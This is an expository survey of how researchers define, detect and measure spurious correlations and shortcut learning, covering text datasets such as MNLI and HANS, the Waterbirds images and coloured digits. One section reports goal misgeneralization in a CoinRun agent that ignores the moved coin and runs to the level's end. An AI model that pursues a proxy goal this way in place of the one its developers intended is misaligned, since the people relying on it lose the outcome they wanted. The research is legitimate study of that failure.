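The test measures imbalance, but someone still has to decide whether an imbalance is a fault. Gardner and colleagues had to decide this when they studied a question of grammar. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last phrase belongs to the verb, and in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" it belongs to the noun. They looked for pairs of verb and preposition that predict where the phrase belongs. When the verb is "have", a phrase starting with "of" almost always belongs to the noun, but they say in a footnote that this is not an artifact, because English hardly ever lets "of" attach to "have". The test would have flagged this pair, so the exception, though sensible, rests on their knowledge of English.

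### Pizza, sushi and "wasn't"

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, examined the rule with a toy grammar that writes restaurant reviews such as "The pizza was delicious". The grammar first chooses a food and a verdict together. A number α between −1 and 1 sets how closely they are linked:

- pizza with a positive verdict, or sushi with a negative one: probability $(1+\alpha)/4$ each
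- pizza with a negative verdict, or sushi with a positive one: probability $(1-\alpha)/4$ each

It then generates the wording of the verdict. A positive review contains "was delicious" with probability $\beta_+$ and otherwise "wasn't disappointing". A negative review contains "was disappointing" with probability $\beta_-$ and otherwise "wasn't delicious". Eisenstein's grammar allows more wordings, but one of each kind is enough to show how it works.

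In 1,000 reviews generated with α = 0.6, $\beta_+$ = 0.9 and $\beta_-$ = 0.8, on average 400 of the 500 pizza reviews are positive. Across both foods, 450 reviews contain "was delicious", 50 "wasn't disappointing", 400 "was disappointing" and 100 "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" therefore appears in 550 reviews, of which 450, or 82 per cent, are positive, compared with 80 per cent of the reviews containing "pizza".

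By this count, the two words are about equally good evidence of a happy customer. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" in any of these reviews leaves the label the same, while changing "delicious" to "disappointing" always reverses it. So a word can be informative even though changing it never changes the label.

Conversely, a word can affect the verdict without being correlated with it. With α = 0 and both β values at 0.5, the four wordings are equally common, and exactly half the reviews containing any given word are positive, yet changing "was" to "wasn't" still reverses every verdict. The table shows these two cases and some others.

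| α | $\beta_+$ | $\beta_-$ | Positive, given "pizza" | Positive, given "wasn't" | Positive, given "delicious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 80% | 33% | 82% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Making "pizza" uninformative only takes equal numbers of happy and unhappy customers for each food. If most happy customers write "was delicious", as in the fourth row, "delicious" is uninformative only if nearly all the unhappy ones write "wasn't delicious", which makes "wasn't" a strong sign of a complaint. Only the last row satisfies the rule for every word, and it requires people to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". Few people would call a set of reviews biased for failing to meet that condition. Eisenstein concludes that Gardner and colleagues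 put too much of the blame on annotators' biases. The number of such conditions also grows with the grammar, so real text will almost never meet them all.

The difference between "pizza" and "delicious" matters when a model moves to new data. We can easily imagine a town that prefers sushi, where α is negative, but it is much harder to imagine one where "delicious" is an insult. We know this from what the words mean and what a restaurant review is for. We couldn't learn it from word counts in the first town, because 80 and 82 per cent are nearly the same.

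Eisenstein's central claim is that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without such domain knowledge. The knowledge doesn't have to be a full causal model of language. A developer may know only that swapping the actors' names in a film review shouldn't change its sentiment, even if some actors tend to appear in better films. That is enough to build a test or generate extra training examples.

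Eisenstein also points out a limit of the causal alternative, counterfactual invariance, which tests whether the label stays the same when a feature changes. It does not distinguish "wasn't" from "delicious", because changing either word reverses the label. Yet researchers have long worried about models that associate "not" with contradiction, while few worry about models that associate "delicious" with praise. Neither the causal criterion nor the word-count criterion justifies that difference. Eisenstein tentatively suggests that each word should directly inform only a few tasks. Because "not" appears so widely, it would be a poor candidate for a direct link to any particular label.

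### "Spielberg" and "not"

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers use "spurious" for two kinds of word that call for different treatment. Their example of one kind is "Spielberg" in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", a review that is still positive when the name is blanked out. Their example of the other is "not" in the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", paired with the premise that the differential compounds to a hefty sum over time. If "not" is blanked out, readers can't tell whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise.

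They make the distinction exact with two quantities from the theory of causation. Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, introduces them with a legal problem: a court has to decide whether the defendant's action more probably than not caused the plaintiff's damage. Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, later used the same quantities to assess the features a network learns. Let $X_i$ be a feature of a text, $X_{-i}$ everything else in the text, and $Y(X_i=x_i)$ the label the text would have if someone set the feature to $x_i$. The probability of necessity is

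$$\text{PN}=P\big(Y(X_i\neq x_i)\neq y \,\big|\, X_i=x_i,\ X_{-i}=x_{-i},\ Y=y\big).$$

It starts from a text that has both the feature and the label, and gives the chance that the label would change if the feature did. The probability of sufficiency is

$$\text{PS}=P\big(Y(X_i=x_i)=y \,\big|\, X_i\neq x_i,\ X_{-i}=x_{-i},\ Y\neq y\big).$$

The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding a feature to a text would produce the label, given that the text has neither. Joshi and colleagues average this and the probability of necessity over many texts, because both can vary with context. In "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", for instance, the sentiment depends on which film is named.

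"Spielberg" has low probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, and they call such features irrelevant. "Not" has a high probability of necessity but, they argue, a low probability of sufficiency (PS), because many sentences containing "not" contradict nothing. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, so both words count as spurious, even though a model should ignore "Spielberg" and has to use "not" to read correctly.

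To estimate necessity, they blanked out a feature, had a language model fill the gap with something else, and labelled the results themselves. On 20 examples, necessity was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap (many of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise), and 0 for a pair of exclamation marks. The contrast is large and fits common sense, but the sample is tiny and the labellers knew what to expect. They report no such estimates of sufficiency.

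A word can have a probability of sufficiency (PS) of 1 and still mislead a model. In the pizza grammar, the PS of "wasn't" for a negative review covers only positive reviews without "wasn't", all of which contain "was delicious". Changing "was" to "wasn't" makes every one negative, so PS is 1 and "wasn't" counts as not spurious. Yet a model that took "wasn't" as proof of a complaint would misread every "wasn't disappointing". The formula misses this because it leaves out reviews that are already negative, where the same change would turn a complaint into praise.

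Both quantities also depend on what would have happened to a text that nobody wrote. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) cites examples of Pearl's in which a causal diagram, even with all its probabilities filled in, determines only a range for these quantities. This is less of an obstacle for language than for lawsuits, because a researcher can write the missing sentence and ask people what it means.

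### Balancing the data and erasing the feature

Joshi and colleagues used the distinction to explain some puzzling results from the language models of the time. Their main model was RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, which they trained on MNLI, another collection of premises and hypotheses. To create an irrelevant feature, they added two exclamation marks to the end of a quarter of the hypotheses and arranged for 90 per cent of those pairs to be neutral. Their main necessary feature was word overlap.

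They first balanced the data by splitting the pairs into high-overlap and low-overlap groups and making all the labels equally common within each. They then trained models on one group and tested them on the other. The models could not use overlap to predict the labels, but those trained on high-overlap pairs still did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments. When they split the pairs by exclamation marks instead, performance was about the same in both groups.

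Their explanation is that the two overlap groups require different skills. A model needs to know that "whole" and "entire" are synonyms to see that "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails "It stayed cold for the entire week". It needs to know that northern Canada is cold to infer "He stays in a cold place" from "He lives in the northern part of Canada". Balancing the labels removes a misleading cue but doesn't teach the model such facts.

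They then tried erasing features from the network's internal activity. The method repeatedly finds a direction from which a simple classifier can read the feature and removes that direction. After about 300 rounds, most of the information about overlap was gone, and accuracy fell sharply on high-overlap pairs that were not entailments. Erasing the exclamation-mark feature did not significantly change accuracy.

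A third experiment measured how easily a simple classifier could read a feature from the network after different kinds of training. In the table, a higher score means the feature is easier to read.

| Training method | Exclamation marks | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.6 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Balancing by dropping examples | 10.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Reducing the worst group's loss | 14.7 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
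| Product of experts | 42.9 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Debiased focal loss | 48.5 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The last two methods give more weight to examples whose labels the suspect feature does not predict. None of the methods made overlap or negation harder to detect, as we should expect if a network needs them. A network that represents "not good" correctly also represents the presence of "not". The exclamation marks became much harder to detect under two methods, but only slightly harder under product of experts, and slightly easier under debiased focal loss. After balancing, a simple classifier could still detect them with 97.7 per cent accuracy. So the contrast between irrelevant and necessary features holds on the whole, but depends on the training method.

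The distinction also complicates tests for reliance on overlap. HANS, a well-known test, contains pairs in which the premise includes every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it. RoBERTa-large was right on 56.2 per cent of these, compared with 93.6 per cent of the high-overlap, non-entailment pairs from MNLI. HANS uses passives and words such as "probably" in ways that are rare in MNLI, so some of its difficulty may come from unfamiliar grammar. A tester can swap the name "Spielberg" and check that the answer stays the same, but testing overlap requires changing something else in the sentence to get a different label, and the model may fail because of that change instead.

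### Four phrases and a truth table

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, question whether balancing could ever remove all spurious correlations. They distinguish three definitions of spurious correlation in language research.

| Their name | A correlation is spurious if | "Cat" for contradiction | "Amazing" for praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenuine | It exists for no apparent reason | Spurious | Not spurious |
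| Ungeneralizable | It fails in new contexts | Probably spurious | Depends on how often it must fail |
| Every-word | It links any single word to a label | Spurious | Spurious |

"Cat" goes with contradiction in SNLI, apparently because of how people wrote the examples. Schwartz and Stanovsky find the ingenuine definition appealing but subjective, and note that the ungeneralizable one leaves open how much a correlation must matter. The every-word definition, which is Gardner and colleagues' rule, avoids both problems. Their objection is that it stops at an arbitrary point, which they show with a dataset of four phrases:

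| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the dataset passes the test for single words. A model that learns what the words mean can classify every phrase correctly, but a model can also memorise the four pairs. It will then label "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good", and it will have no basis for labelling "good", which never appears alone in the dataset. Balancing single words hasn't removed this shortcut, so by the same reasoning pairs of words should be balanced too.

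Balancing pairs can leave nothing to learn. In the XOR function, the label is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

| Inputs | Correct label | Label of the example added to balance the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

With only the correct labels, neither input predicts the answer by itself, but the two together determine it. Adding the last column balances the pairs, so each pair appears with both answers. Similarly, if the longest document in a text dataset has $n$ words, balancing every combination of up to $n$ words removes all the signal.

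This is a good argument against balancing everything, but Gardner and colleagues never proposed that. They want the information to lie in combinations of words, and the four phrases meet their definition perfectly. They also admit that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. No sensible annotator would add the last column of the XOR table to real text, since that would mean labelling "not bad" as both praise and complaint. The argument works better against automatic filtering, in which dataset makers delete the examples that a strong model classifies easily. Stronger filtering models remove subtler patterns, and nobody has shown how to tell when they start removing the meaning.

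Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that many of these correlations are worth learning. They cite estimates that a text states only about 12 per cent of the information it conveys, so readers have to fill in the rest with defaults, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift or that elephants are usually taller than zebras. A person asked in 2022 who the president of the United States was would have said Joe Biden, although the answer is different if the conversation is about 2019 or the television series *The West Wing*. A model trained on data in which every default was balanced out would have no defaults to use when the context is missing. Similarly, someone who found a scrap of a review with only the word "amazing" on it would be sensible to guess that the reviewer liked the film.

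Defaults can mislead a model. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a version of RoBERTa-large the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The model classified it as positive with 99.99 per cent confidence, apparently because of "great" and "surprise", though a reader can't tell whether the writer was pleased. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer a model that declines to answer such cases or asks for more information. They make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between gender and occupation, and think it reasonable to stop a model from learning those defaults at all.

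### What a test may leave out

Gardner and colleagues' best reply, which they partly make themselves, is that their rule is for people who want to find out whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. For that purpose, the word "amazing" is a distraction. They agree that a developer who only wants to sort film reviews should use it as a cue.

Suppose that 95 of every 100 reviews containing "amazing" are positive. A program that checks only for that word is right on 95 of them, which might be accurate enough for a website. But a researcher could learn almost nothing from that score about whether the program can read. On a balanced test, where half the sentences say something like "not amazing", the program is right half the time and a competent reader does much better. Teachers writing a multiple-choice exam take similar care. If the longest answer were usually the right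 one, they would change the answers, even though noticing such patterns is a useful skill elsewhere.

The reply answers much of the criticism. An exam doesn't have to resemble ordinary writing, so the last row of the pizza table can be unnatural. The exam can also leave out useful defaults, as long as some other test covers them. But the reply supports a narrower rule than the one Gardner and colleagues state. They say that balanced data is needed to evaluate models and "(presumably)" to train them. The exam argument doesn't support the claim about training, since a student can learn from ordinary books and still take a carefully balanced exam. Understanding language also includes knowing what to assume when a speaker leaves something out, so an exam that removes every default tests only part of it. The rule is defensible if "spurious" means "unfair as a clue in this exam", but it doesn't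 follow that a model in use is making a mistake when it relies on the same word.

### An automatic detector

Some recent detectors still begin with correlation. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Jaimes (2025) scores two-word phrases by how strongly they are associated with a label, adjusted for how common they are. Each of the top 15 phrases for contradiction appeared with that label more than 85 per cent of the time. This score can't distinguish phrases that happen to accompany contradictions from phrases that create them.

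*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) adds two more steps. Its system first shows a language model batches of training examples without labels and prompts it to list superficial patterns that must be "task irrelevant" and "not be essential for task correctness". An idea of relevance therefore enters at the start, but it comes from a language model instead of a developer. The system then keeps the patterns that are clearly associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. On MNLI, this reduced 625 suggested patterns to 10.

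The last step checks whether a particular classifier relies on the pattern. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same, and another language model checks that the label hasn't changed. UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. By this test, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The pattern with the strongest correlation was "always" or a similar word in the premise with "never" or a similar word in the hypothesis, but it didn't count as a shortcut for either model. It had only 27 usable examples, so the test may have missed a real effect, but it's also possible for a model not to use a correlation that exists in the data.

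| Pattern and label | Average change in BERT's probability for the label | UNMASK's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words, for entailment | −15.0 points | Shortcut |
| Negation words in the hypothesis, for contradiction | −7.9 points | Shortcut |
| Names of ethnic or religious groups, for a toxic comment | −52.1 points | Shortcut |
| "Idiot", "stupid" and similar words, for a toxic comment | −66.8 points | Shortcut |
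| Praise or criticism, for a film review's sentiment | −0.7 points | Not a shortcut |

The rewriting often removed several patterns at once, so each figure is an upper limit on the effect of one pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava explain the last row by saying that words such as "terrible" express a review's negative label, whereas negation and overlap are logically independent of whether one sentence contradicts or entails another. But "idiot" surely expresses toxicity much as "terrible" expresses a negative opinion, and UNMASK classifies the two words in opposite ways. Its classifications depend on how the classifier being tested responds to rewriting. BERT could apparently still recognise a bad review without "terrible", but it often missed a toxic comment without the insult.

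The claim about negation is also hard to accept, given Joshi and colleagues' example of the differential that will not grow. UNMASK's own showcase example has the same problem. In the premise, Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. In the original hypothesis, neither kind may, because no one knows this style of construction. In the rewritten version, the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The rewrite removes the words on UNMASK's list, but the sentence is as negative as before, and must be to contradict the premise.

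UNMASK therefore doesn't separate irrelevant words from necessary ones. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if a word were removed, but UNMASK's instructions rule out any rewriting that changes the label. Exclamation marks and "not" can both pass, even though the rewriter can delete the exclamation marks but has to find another way of saying "not". A detector could record that difference by deleting the pattern, changing nothing else and asking people to label the result, much as Joshi and colleagues did with their 20 examples.

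UNMASK's findings are still useful. If a classifier's confidence in a contradiction drops sharply when the same contradiction is reworded, the classifier relies too heavily on particular words, even if negation itself is essential. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns they found to retrain BERT, and their most successful method raised its accuracy on HANS from 52.4 to 65.0 per cent. The classifier needed to depend less on the word "not" while still detecting when a sentence denies something.

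## Whether data alone can show which feature is spurious

UNMASK first uses a language model to label patterns as irrelevant to a task. A detector that needed only the training data would avoid that step and any dispute over whose standard of relevance to use. A small collection of bird photographs illustrates how much such a detector could determine.

### Naming the bird and naming the habitat

Suppose the collection has 500 photographs of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds. As in the Waterbirds training set, 95 per cent of each kind appear on the matching background.

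| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 475 | 25 |
| Landbirds | 25 | 475 |

Someone who guesses the bird from the background alone is right 95 per cent of the time, as is someone who guesses the background from the bird alone. The correlation is 0.9 in either direction, and each feature carries about 0.71 bits of information about the other. Swapping the table's rows and columns changes only their names.

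Which feature is spurious depends on the task, even when the photographs are the same. If the task is to name the bird, the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. A model that classifies by background mislabels all 50 of the mismatched photographs, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. But an ecologist might use the same photographs to train a model that names the habitat, which makes the background the core feature and the bird the spurious one. A model that classifies by bird would then mislabel the same 50 photographs and also have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

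The labels of those 50 photographs do change, and a learner that receives the labels can use them. In the bird task, the bird matches the label in all 1,000 photographs and the background matches it in only 950. This difference is real but limited evidence. If a hurried annotator labeled half of the mismatched photographs by the background, the bird and the background would each match 975 labels, and the difference would disappear.

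Now suppose the match is 100 per cent, with 500 waterbirds on water and 500 landbirds on land. Let the label 1 stand for "waterbird" in the bird task and "water" in the habitat task, and let 0 stand for "landbird" and "land". No learner that sees only the training set can then succeed at both tasks on a waterbird photographed on land:

1. Every training photograph has the same label in both tasks, so the two training sets are one and the same set, $D$.
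2. From $D$, the learner produces a classifier $f$. Since $D$ is the same for both tasks, so is $f$.
3. Let $x$ be a new photograph of a waterbird on land. The correct answer is 1 in the bird task and 0 in the habitat task.
4. $f(x)$ can't be both 1 and 0, so $f$ is wrong in at least one task.

Randomness in training doesn't help. If the learner ends up answering 1 with probability $p$, it errs with probability $1-p$ in the bird task and $p$ in the habitat task. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. More examples of the same kind would make no difference, as in Yang and colleagues' theorem.

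The ways around the proof all either add something to the data or give up on the task. The developer could add labelled photographs of waterbirds on land. The learner could decline to answer whenever bird and background disagree, which avoids mistakes but completes neither task. If the label were the word "waterbird", a model that already knew English could work out what the developer wants. A current general-purpose model would probably succeed this way, but it would rely on its knowledge of English as well as the 1,000 photographs.

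### The coin at the end of the level

Training data can fail to show which feature is spurious even when developers have written down the intended function exactly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a well-known example from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The agent played CoinRun, a simple video game. It started at the left of each level, dodged enemies and obstacles, and earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same points in every level.

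When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. It still dodged the obstacles competently, so it had learned to play but was pursuing the wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, since an agent often touches the coin in passing. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

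Even within Langosco and colleagues' agent, two parts learned different goals. The actor chose the moves, and the critic estimated future reward. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to go right, and the critic to value reaching the wall. Both goals fit the training levels as well as the intended goal did.

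In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure only if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". If they had wanted it to collect yellow things, the same behaviour would have been a success.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Like labelled photographs of waterbirds on land, these levels show which feature is spurious. They do so because the reward moves with the coin, and the reward moves with the coin because the designers wanted the agent to reach it.

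### What decides when the data do not

A trained network still gives some answer when shown an image of a waterbird on land. Researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever inclines the network toward one answer over another, such as its design and training procedure.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, studied this bias by training networks on pictures of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures in which the cues disagreed. A small blue triangle might have the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3, so the network's answer shows which cue it follows. They also proved that no network can follow both colour and shape perfectly on such pictures, which is a version of the bird result.

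Three quite different network designs preferred colour. Their answers matched the colour close to 100 per cent of the time. For two of the designs, answers matched any other cue 33.3 per cent of the time, which is chance level with three classes. With photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these cues fully explained the networks' perfect accuracy on faces like those in training, so the networks were probably also using something nobody had labelled. The order of preference stayed much the same over ten random starting points.

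Scimeca and colleagues explain the networks' order of preference among cues by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a thing. Far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple one. Their estimates of each cue's complexity agreed well with the networks' preferences. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reported a similar preference in an earlier experiment, where the more abstract cue, a set of symbols, took by far the longest to learn. When the experimenters made the simple cue unreliable, the network began to use the symbols too.

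A network can prefer the simple feature even when the data do favour the other one. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for artificial data in which each example is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The label $y$ depends on the first two numbers, and the third usually agrees with it:

$$y=-x_1x_2, \qquad P(x_3=y)=1-\lambda.$$

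The label is again the XOR function of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it is +1 when they differ. This rule is always right, while $x_3$ is wrong in a proportion $\lambda$ of the examples, so a learner that looked for the most accurate rule would choose XOR. But a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters after each batch of examples, learns $x_3$ first.

At the start of training, putting more weight on $x_3$ reduces the loss immediately, because $x_3$ correlates with the label by itself. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ does, so the gradient towards combining them is much weaker. The network soon becomes confident on the examples where $x_3$ predicts the label correctly. These are the great majority, so once their loss is small, little gradient remains for learning XOR.

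If $\lambda$ shrinks fast enough as $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on the examples where $x_3$ matches the label and zero on the others. This happens even when the network has roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if $x_3$ were uninformative. With a weaker correlation, simulations suggest that the network can learn XOR later, although some of its units keep tracking $x_3$.

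Whether a simple feature is spurious depends on the task. In the bird photographs, a large area of water is probably easier to learn than the shape of a duck, whether the labels name birds or habitats. The preference for simple features therefore hurts a model that names birds and helps one that names habitats. LaBonte and Muthukumar can call $x_3$ spurious because they chose XOR as the label. If they had chosen $x_3$ as the label, learning it first would have been correct.

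The preference also depends on how the network is trained. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) conclude from a theoretical model that using the whole dataset for every update favours shortcuts, while using small batches favours core features. In their experiments on coloured digits, smaller batches also reduced reliance on colour. Any apparent conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof comes from different assumptions. Li and colleagues assume that the network already contains a separate part for each feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar do not, and their proof requires fairly large batches. They show how learning the shortcut can keep the other feature from developing.

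### Finding the feature without annotations

Some methods nevertheless do well on benchmarks without anyone labeling the spurious feature or dividing the data into environments, but they have to add an assumption to do so.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved this for the kind of data that Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation uses. Lin and colleagues considered what happens when someone pools the environments and loses track of which examples came from which. They gave two ways in which the same coloured digits could have arisen:

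| Which feature is stable | Environment | Shape matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | A | 75% | 80% |
| Shape | B | 75% | 90% |
| Colour | A | 80% | 85% |
| Colour | B | 70% | 85% |

Pooling A and B in equal numbers gives the same data in both cases. Shape and colour both match the label in 63.75 per cent of examples, only colour in 21.25 per cent, only shape in 11.25 per cent and neither in 3.75 per cent. A method that uses only the pooled data can't determine whether colour is the spurious feature or the stable one. Unlike the birds and backgrounds in the proof above, shape and colour disagree in almost a third of the examples, but these disagreements don't show which feature is spurious because neither feature predicts the label perfectly.

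Lin and colleagues also proved more generally that any such pooled data could have come from a different process with different stable features. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) makes a similar argument about graphs, which are networks of points and links. Its example pools data from two environments so that the stable and unstable parts of each graph predict the label equally well. Two methods designed to recover the environments from such data did worse than ordinary training.

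Lin and colleagues then built both versions of the coloured digits and reversed the unstable feature in the test data.

| Method | Given the environments? | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |

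Only the method that knew the environments did well both when shape was the stable feature and when colour was. Environment inference slightly outperformed it in the first column of results, despite having less information. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) explains that the method starts with a reference model and looks for a division of the data that makes the features this model uses as unstable as possible. The supporting proof assumes that the reference model relies only on the spurious feature. This is roughly true when shape is stable and an ordinary network relies on colour. When colour is the stable feature, the assumption fails and the method discards colour, which it should keep.

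Lin and colleagues' method uses extra information about each example, such as the date or place of a photograph. This information is often easy to get, and they proved under what conditions it is enough. But it has to divide the data in a way that reveals the unstable feature. For example, dates won't help if the proportion of waterbirds photographed on land stays the same over time.

Other methods try to identify the examples that break the spurious rule, usually by finding those that a network gets wrong early in training. These methods rely on the network learning the shortcut first. Researchers also have to choose when in training to check for errors, and they usually do so using data that someone has already divided into groups.

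Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids that choice by examining the network after training. Kumar proposes that the network classifies most Waterbirds pictures by a shared rule and memorises the exceptions one at a time, so its answers on the exceptions should be easier to change. The method blurs every training picture and flags those where the network's answer changes.

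| Group | Pictures | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The method found 70 per cent of the mismatched pictures, but 293 of the 462 pictures it flagged were matched ones. Kumar then retrained the network, giving the flagged and unflagged pictures of each class equal weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent when Kumar used the true groups. The method achieved most of the gain from using the true groups with very little effort, but the result comes from one dataset, one training run per method and one strength of blur.

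The method assumes that fragile examples are the ones a developer should care about. This is mostly true on Waterbirds. But a network also has to memorise pictures with wrong labels, so the method may well flag those too. Retraining would then give more weight to the annotators' mistakes.

The type of blur also matters. Kumar's removes fine detail but keeps colour and coarse structure, so it probably obscures a beak more than a lake. On a chest X-ray, the same blur might erase the metal token but leave the outline of the lungs. The method could then flag the patients the network had classified by the token, who are the majority that follow the spurious rule. If every bird were on its matching background, the method would have no exceptions to find.

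### Measures that need the answer first

A different approach is to measure how spurious a dataset is before training anything. Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, start with a core feature $F$, a spurious feature $B$ and a label $Y$. They divide what the two features together tell us about the label into four parts: what only $F$ provides, what only $B$ provides, what either provides alone, and what they provide only in combination. Their measure of spuriousness is the part that only $B$ provides, called its unique information:

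$$\text{Uni}(Y{:}B \mid F)=\min_{Q\in\Delta_P} I_Q(Y;B \mid F).$$

Here $I_Q(Y;B \mid F)$ is the information $B$ adds about $Y$ when $F$ is already known. The minimum is over $\Delta_P$, the set of all distributions $Q$ that keep the observed relations between $Y$ and $F$ and between $Y$ and $B$. This minimum is zero exactly when we could add noise to $F$ and get a substitute that predicts $Y$ just as $B$ does.

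For the bird task with a 95 per cent match, we can make such a substitute by taking the true bird and misreporting it 5 per cent of the time. The background then has no unique information, so the dataset's spuriousness is zero. It stays zero if up to 10 per cent of the birds are too blurred to identify, because guessing at random on those mislabels at most 5 per cent of all the birds. If more are blurred, the background has some unique information. With a 100 per cent match and clear pictures, the measure is zero again, although this is the case in which a learner can't tell the two tasks apart.

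In the real Waterbirds data, Halder and colleagues found that the background had far more unique information than the bird. This is probably because their program first reduces the pixels of each region to a few clusters, which may capture scenery better than species. The measure still seems useful for comparing versions of one dataset, since the unique information fell and worst-group accuracy rose as they mixed up the backgrounds.

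Someone has to decide which feature is $B$ before using the formula. If we swap the names, it gives the unique information in the bird, and the two numbers don't show which of them measures spuriousness. In *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), Halder and colleagues compare several candidate measures and propose a new one, which agreed with models' worst-group accuracy across six benchmark datasets. They also use the four parts to predict when either feature alone would be enough. That could warn a developer about photographs with a 100 per cent match, but the developer would still have to choose which feature to treat as spurious.

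Li and colleagues make the dependence on such choices explicit by defining a shortcut relative to another feature and to a particular model. To compare background with bird, take all pairs of pictures with different backgrounds but the same kind of bird, and all pairs with different birds but the same kind of background. For each set of pairs $\Omega_k$, where $k$ is the feature that differs, calculate

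$$S_k(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_{f(X_i),f(X_j)}-\delta_{Y(X_i),Y(X_j)} \,\big|\, (X_i,X_j)\sim\Omega_k\big],$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if its two subscripts are equal and 0 if they aren't. The feature with the lower score is a shortcut relative to the other, and half the difference is the shortcut bias.

A model that follows only the background in the bird task gives different answers for two ducks on different backgrounds, although their labels are the same, so the score for background is −1. The model gives the same answer for a duck and a robin on the same lake, although their labels differ, so the score for bird is +1. The shortcut bias is 1, the highest possible. In the habitat task, the same model's answers always match the labels, so both scores are zero and there is no shortcut.

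The definition works for both tasks only because it uses $Y$, the true label for every picture, including the mismatched ones. A training set with a 100 per cent match has no pairs of either kind, so the scores must be computed from other pictures that someone has labelled.

The definition is also very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a task has a core feature, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to that feature. The model's own answer counts as a feature under their definition, and it can usually serve as the shortcut. A model that made a few random mistakes on blurred birds would therefore count as using a shortcut.

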